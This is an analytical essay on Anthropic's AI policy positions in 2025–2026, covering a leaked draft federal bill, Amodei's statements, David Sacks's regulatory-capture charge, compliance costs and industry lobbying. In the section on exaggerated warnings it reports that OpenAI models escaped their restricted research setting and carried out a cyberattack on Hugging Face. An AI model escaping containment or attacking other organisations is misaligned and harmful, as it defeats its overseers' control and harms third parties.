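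Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the spokesperson's defence that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". Much of it does, but where the framework offered a choice, the draft tended to take the lighter option, going through the courts and leaving out licences. The draft still preempted state laws, although the framework had made preemption conditional on its strongest measures.

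The draft seems much more consistent with the October 2025 statement than with what Anthropic said in June 2026, which was the basis on which people felt betrayed. It proposed a single national standard that would replace state laws on the same subject, and it would have required far more of developers than the transparency rules Amodei was advocating in October 2025.

### Cimino's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics on X within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework in legislative form, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted. He said the company would revise the preemption language to make clear that states could still help set standards for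 evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. His political reason for including preemption was that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass a law that did not constrain regulation.

Cimino said that since 2024 Anthropic had accepted preemption only in return for "a very strong federal standard". The June 2025 *New York Times* article supports this only if a duty to publish safety practices counts as a very strong standard.

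He was more accurate about the figures of $1 billion and 50 people, which do come from Californian law. But SB 53 uses them to define the risks that developers must assess and write about, while the draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model. The draft also required the danger to be imminent, whereas California's definition requires only that it be foreseeable and material. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

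Amodei wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act over dangerous workplaces, but under a standard demanding enough to prevent abuse. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and had sided with Anthropic against Sacks a year earlier, rejected the comparison because workplace hazards are limited, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He argued that the government should be able to halt the model first and argue afterwards. He took seriously the risk that officials might abuse this power, but thought Anthropic was putting its business first.

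### A floor instead of a uniform standard

Amodei changed the position on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Parekh reads this as allowing the government to stop a training run as well as a release. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that any federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

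This answers the second question from October 2025 by rejecting uniform rules, since California and Illinois could still set different requirements above a federal floor. Amodei gave the urgency of the situation as his reason. The essay also came six weeks after the leak and shortly after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which made a stronger federal bill more plausible. This timing may have influenced him, though the company had been moving towards stricter rules since at least June.

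A week later, in the December post, he replied to a safety advocate who doubted that Anthropic would support strong laws. According to 凤凰网科技's translation, he conceded two mistakes over the draft bill and took responsibility for both. He said the company should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and that the preemption language, which he had not read, was too broad. He described the draft as a quick attempt to put the framework into legal language, as part of a longer process, and not a serious push to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have gone through every word twice, as he did with SB 1047.

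The explanation is plausible, and it is supported by the fact that the text was unfinished, with the penalties left blank. But it fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Legislative text that a leading AI company gives to congressional offices can also shape a law, whether or not the company's chief executive has read it.

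Amodei defended making the government go to court. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to develop a rigorous process and may end up approving too much, while one that must justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter in practice. He said Anthropic had learned this by looking closely at how such rules work, and admitted that the company had some bias. This is a reasonable argument for judicial review, but it does not explain why the judge should give no weight to the agency's findings, or why the draft mentioned only the harms of blocking.

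He also maintained that Anthropic says the same things in private lobbying as it does in what it publishes. He said the draft bill was an exception, because its preemption clause went further than the framework it was supposed to put into law. He was unsure whether the company would write legislative text again. It might instead offer members of Congress an informal framework for their own bills, and support or try to amend state and federal proposals depending on how well they matched his five principles.

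## How was the statement received, and does the capture charge stand?

Amodei ended *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) with an offer to work with people "of any political stripe". Much of the first coverage was about how he had treated the president. At Fortune, Nolan saw the quotations from Vance as a tactic that used the vice president's words against the White House's own AI adviser. 404 Media wrote more harshly that Amodei "directly grovels to Trump" and clearly meant to calm investors who were watching a Trump official attack the company. The claim about investors is a guess about his motives, but it would explain why he opened with revenue growth, which has little to do with AI policy. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* also described him as going out of his way to reassure Trump, while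 Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) gave a short, neutral summary.

Sacks does not seem to have replied to the statement directly. None of these reports quotes an answer from him, and Nolan wrote that the White House had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Sacks and Amodei argued the point in public almost ten months later, after Sacks had left government.

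### The rematch in August 2026

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks repeated the capture charge on an episode of All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. Gavin Baker, an investor, had said that people he trusted told him Amodei had remarked that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point", which Sacks called hubristic. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called Baker's claim "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it. The remark is hearsay and deserves little weight.

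Amodei's reply on X dealt with capture more directly than his October statement, which had mostly discussed startups as customers. The charge is about competitors, and the reply addressed them. He wrote that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" while helping smaller competitors. He said many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or training spending, or applied only to the most capable models. He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running the best models takes so much computing power.

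Sacks answered that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for long queues. He argued that models would be held up waiting for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints.

Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. He observed that big chains can meet San Francisco's food safety rules more easily than other restaurants can, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He added that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison is weaker than it looks, because opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars, and keeping out one competitor matters more in a market with only a handful of serious ones.

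Sacks's complaint about queues also differs from the charge of capture. A queue for approval would delay Anthropic's models along with everyone else's, so a company thinking only of profit would not obviously want one. It might want one if it could keep selling its approved models while a new competitor waited for permission to sell its first.

The capture charge, as Sacks made it, holds only if four things are true: Anthropic overstates the danger, the resulting fear produces rules, those rules burden rivals more than they burden Anthropic, and they are intended to do so.

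### Are the warnings exaggerated?

Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere, a judgment he based on years of weighing what companies say. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon agreed, and thezvi quotes Roon as finding it "obvious they are sincere". The remark carries more weight because Roon works for a competitor. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, argued that nobody would publish an essay as strange-sounding as Clark's without believing it. These are impressions of character, largely from people who move in the same circles as Clark.

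Albergotti also quotes an objection from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety. Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, but he calls the company's mission hypocritical because the company benefits from how it frames safety. He accuses it of "tractability washing", meaning that if people this worried are building AI anyway, everyone else can feel free to build it too. This criticism is serious but gives little support to Sacks, because Shapira thinks Anthropic makes the danger look more manageable than it is.

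Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar complaint about an essay in which Amodei proposed transparency rules first and binding ones later. SB 53 passed almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, so Transformer saw no reason to expect tougher laws within the year that Amodei thought might be available. If he was right about the danger, he was asking for too little. A company that exaggerated a threat to get regulation would presumably ask for rules strict enough to match it, and Amodei did not do that until June 2026.

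A June 2026 article in The New Republic makes a version of the charge while allowing that Amodei may believe his "scary stories". It argues that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have a business reason to talk only about utopia and catastrophe. If they alone understand what their products can do, nobody else seems qualified to regulate them. More ordinary harms, such as better scams or children who never learn to read, get less attention.

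Sincere people can still be wrong about the risk. The most relevant new evidence comes from OpenAI, which had no interest in proving Anthropic right. Kahn reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the restricted setting where researchers were running them and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. The attack was far less serious than the disasters Amodei describes, but after it, it is hard to maintain that Clark's worries about systems behaving in ways their makers never intended were a lobbying device.

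### Fear, money and legislation

Most lobbying happens in private, so it is hard to establish whether Anthropic's warnings produced the rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, tried to address this problem by interviewing AI policy experts who did not then work for a company developing general-purpose AI. Experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 of the 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, and direct advocacy in 13.

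One of their examples of agenda-setting is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments from 2023. An expert worried that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 fits that description quite well, since it requires large developers to publish the sort of safety framework that Anthropic already had. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that lawmakers are open to this influence because they know they don't understand the technology. They turn to those who do, and the dominant companies that supply the expertise have their own interests. Little of this influence depends on fear, since a company can shape a law by being the first to write down how one might work.

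Companies also use money to shape laws. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the industry gave over $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. The donors include Anthropic, OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z.

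That total includes people who wanted opposite things. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z were spending to block state AI rules and to punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Anthropic and its chief executive were therefore paying for political influence, as Stigler would have expected, but so were the companies that wanted no state rules, so one cannot tell from the donations which side was serving the public.

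Illinois governor JB Pritzker made his own accusation of capture when he signed SB 315 in July 2026. He blamed federal inaction on "special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

### Who bears the cost

The claim about costs is the easiest of the four to test with numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with an AI safety law costs every company $2 million a year, whatever its size.

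| Company's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, companies up to $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (a startup) | 20% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $7 billion (Anthropic's run rate, October 2025) | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |
| $65 billion (Anthropic's reported run rate, August 2026) | about 0.003% | about 0.003% |

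Without an exemption, the startup's burden is 700 times as heavy as Anthropic's was in October 2025. Stigler's theory describes this situation, and a company in Anthropic's position could profit from it. With the exemption, the startup pays nothing. The smallest company covered still carries 14 times Anthropic's burden, but that is 0.4 per cent of its revenue, which is unlikely to drive it out of the market. The burden is also small compared with the cost of entry. An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that regulatory barriers don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", and $2 million is 0.2 per cent of the cost of such a run.

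The exemption leaves some problems. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million would spend the entire $2 million increase on compliance. Legislators can also lower the threshold later. At $100 million, the example figure in Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, the same cost would be 2 per cent of revenue, which would matter to a company with thin margins.

Actual costs also depend on what the law requires. Critics of the Illinois law say it gives leading AI companies what they want and creates new barriers for startups (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). Dougherty explains that the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with massive computing power, so few startups would pay anything directly.

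Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, objected more specifically to the annual third-party audits. He called the rest of the law "defensible" and very close to SB 53. Audits do add to the fixed cost, which weighs most on the smallest company covered. But Kudon's concession matters for the October 2025 quarrel because SB 53, the law Sacks was complaining about, requires no audits.

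Developers of open-weight models are a harder case. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run or alter it, and they can't recall the copies. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore be much easier for Anthropic to obey, since it controls access to Claude. A revenue threshold wouldn't remove that difference. If such a rule led large developers to stop publishing weights, startups that build on free models would suffer too, even if the law exempted them, and some might then become Anthropic's customers. Amodei said in August that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks, but Sacks has more reason to be suspicious on this issue than on any other.

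Conservative commentators have repeated the broader accusation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that tighter regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. Another opinion article in the same publication accuses the company of trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting new liability costs, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports. The disclosure laws mostly spare small companies. Export limits do hurt some of Anthropic's rivals, but those are Chinese laboratories, and keeping more chips in the United States seems unlikely to harm an American startup.

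### Is harming rivals the purpose?

Almost any safety law will help some companies more than others, so finding that Anthropic gains from one does little to settle whether the charge of regulatory capture is true. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions are necessary, so successful lobbying for a law that benefits the public is not capture, even if the company also benefits. They also warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the rules are still under debate.

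On this definition, good evidence for Sacks's charge would be a letter or draft in which Anthropic asked for a provision that burdened smaller rivals and did little for safety. Private lobbying that contradicted the company's public position would also count. Wei and colleagues say many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. The evidence that has emerged about SB 53 weighs against Sacks's theory, because Anthropic proposed an exemption for smaller companies before the law passed. A year earlier, it had also asked California to weaken SB 1047.

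Only three of the interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought developers were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because they had not managed to commercialise their products. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer applies to a company with a run rate of $65 billion. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

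This is the most convincing self-interested explanation of Anthropic's support for SB 53. But the competitors that would have to catch up are companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can easily afford to. Someone who sincerely believed in the danger would also want those companies to publish their safety practices. Whatever Anthropic's motives, the charge that it used fear to crush startups fails for SB 53 because the law costs startups too little to crush them.

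Even opponents of a central AI regulator disagree about how often companies seek regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capture among the dangers of such a regulator, but finds that technology companies in recent decades have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for protection against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules.

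The accusers have interests too. *Reverse regulatory capture* is named for the tactic of alleging regulatory capture in order to oppose regulation, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation. 404 Media thought Sacks's argument would be more persuasive from someone else, since he and Musk had found a better way to shape AI rules for their own benefit, by working for the president. Sacks could still be right about Anthropic, but his motives deserve the same scrutiny as Anthropic's.

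### Capture through weak rules

Sacks was worried about too much regulation, while most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) later raised a similar concern in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, which maps how AI companies influence regulation and calls their power a threat to the rule of law. The methods they found include lobbying, political donations, hiring former policymakers and retaliating against whistleblowers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

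The leaked draft bill would have replaced state laws while making a dangerous model hard to block. If capture usually looks like this, the draft is better evidence against Anthropic than SB 53 is. Anthropic lost some of its defenders over the draft. Mowshowitz had called the capture charge "utterly laughable" in October 2025, but a year later he found the draft unacceptable. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, rejected the idea that the draft was a well-meant attempt to let the government prevent disasters, and called it "a bad joke". Congress has not passed the draft, so it is at most evidence of attempted capture.

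The New Republic compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals to the climate pledges of oil companies. Many of those companies endorsed a global carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to impose, while they lobbied against actual laws they disliked. The New Republic acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since Amodei and Altman have been among the loudest in warning about their own products. Anthropic has also gone further than endorsing an impractical proposal by supporting state laws that passed and apply to it. But it then offered Congress a text that would have overridden some of those laws.

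Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine and agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objected to letting the head of a company decide how fast the race should go when that company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection is harder for Anthropic to answer than Sacks's because it applies even if Amodei's motives are good, and it leads to a very different policy. The New Republic wants "stringent regulations" for Anthropic's products. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI but called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed.
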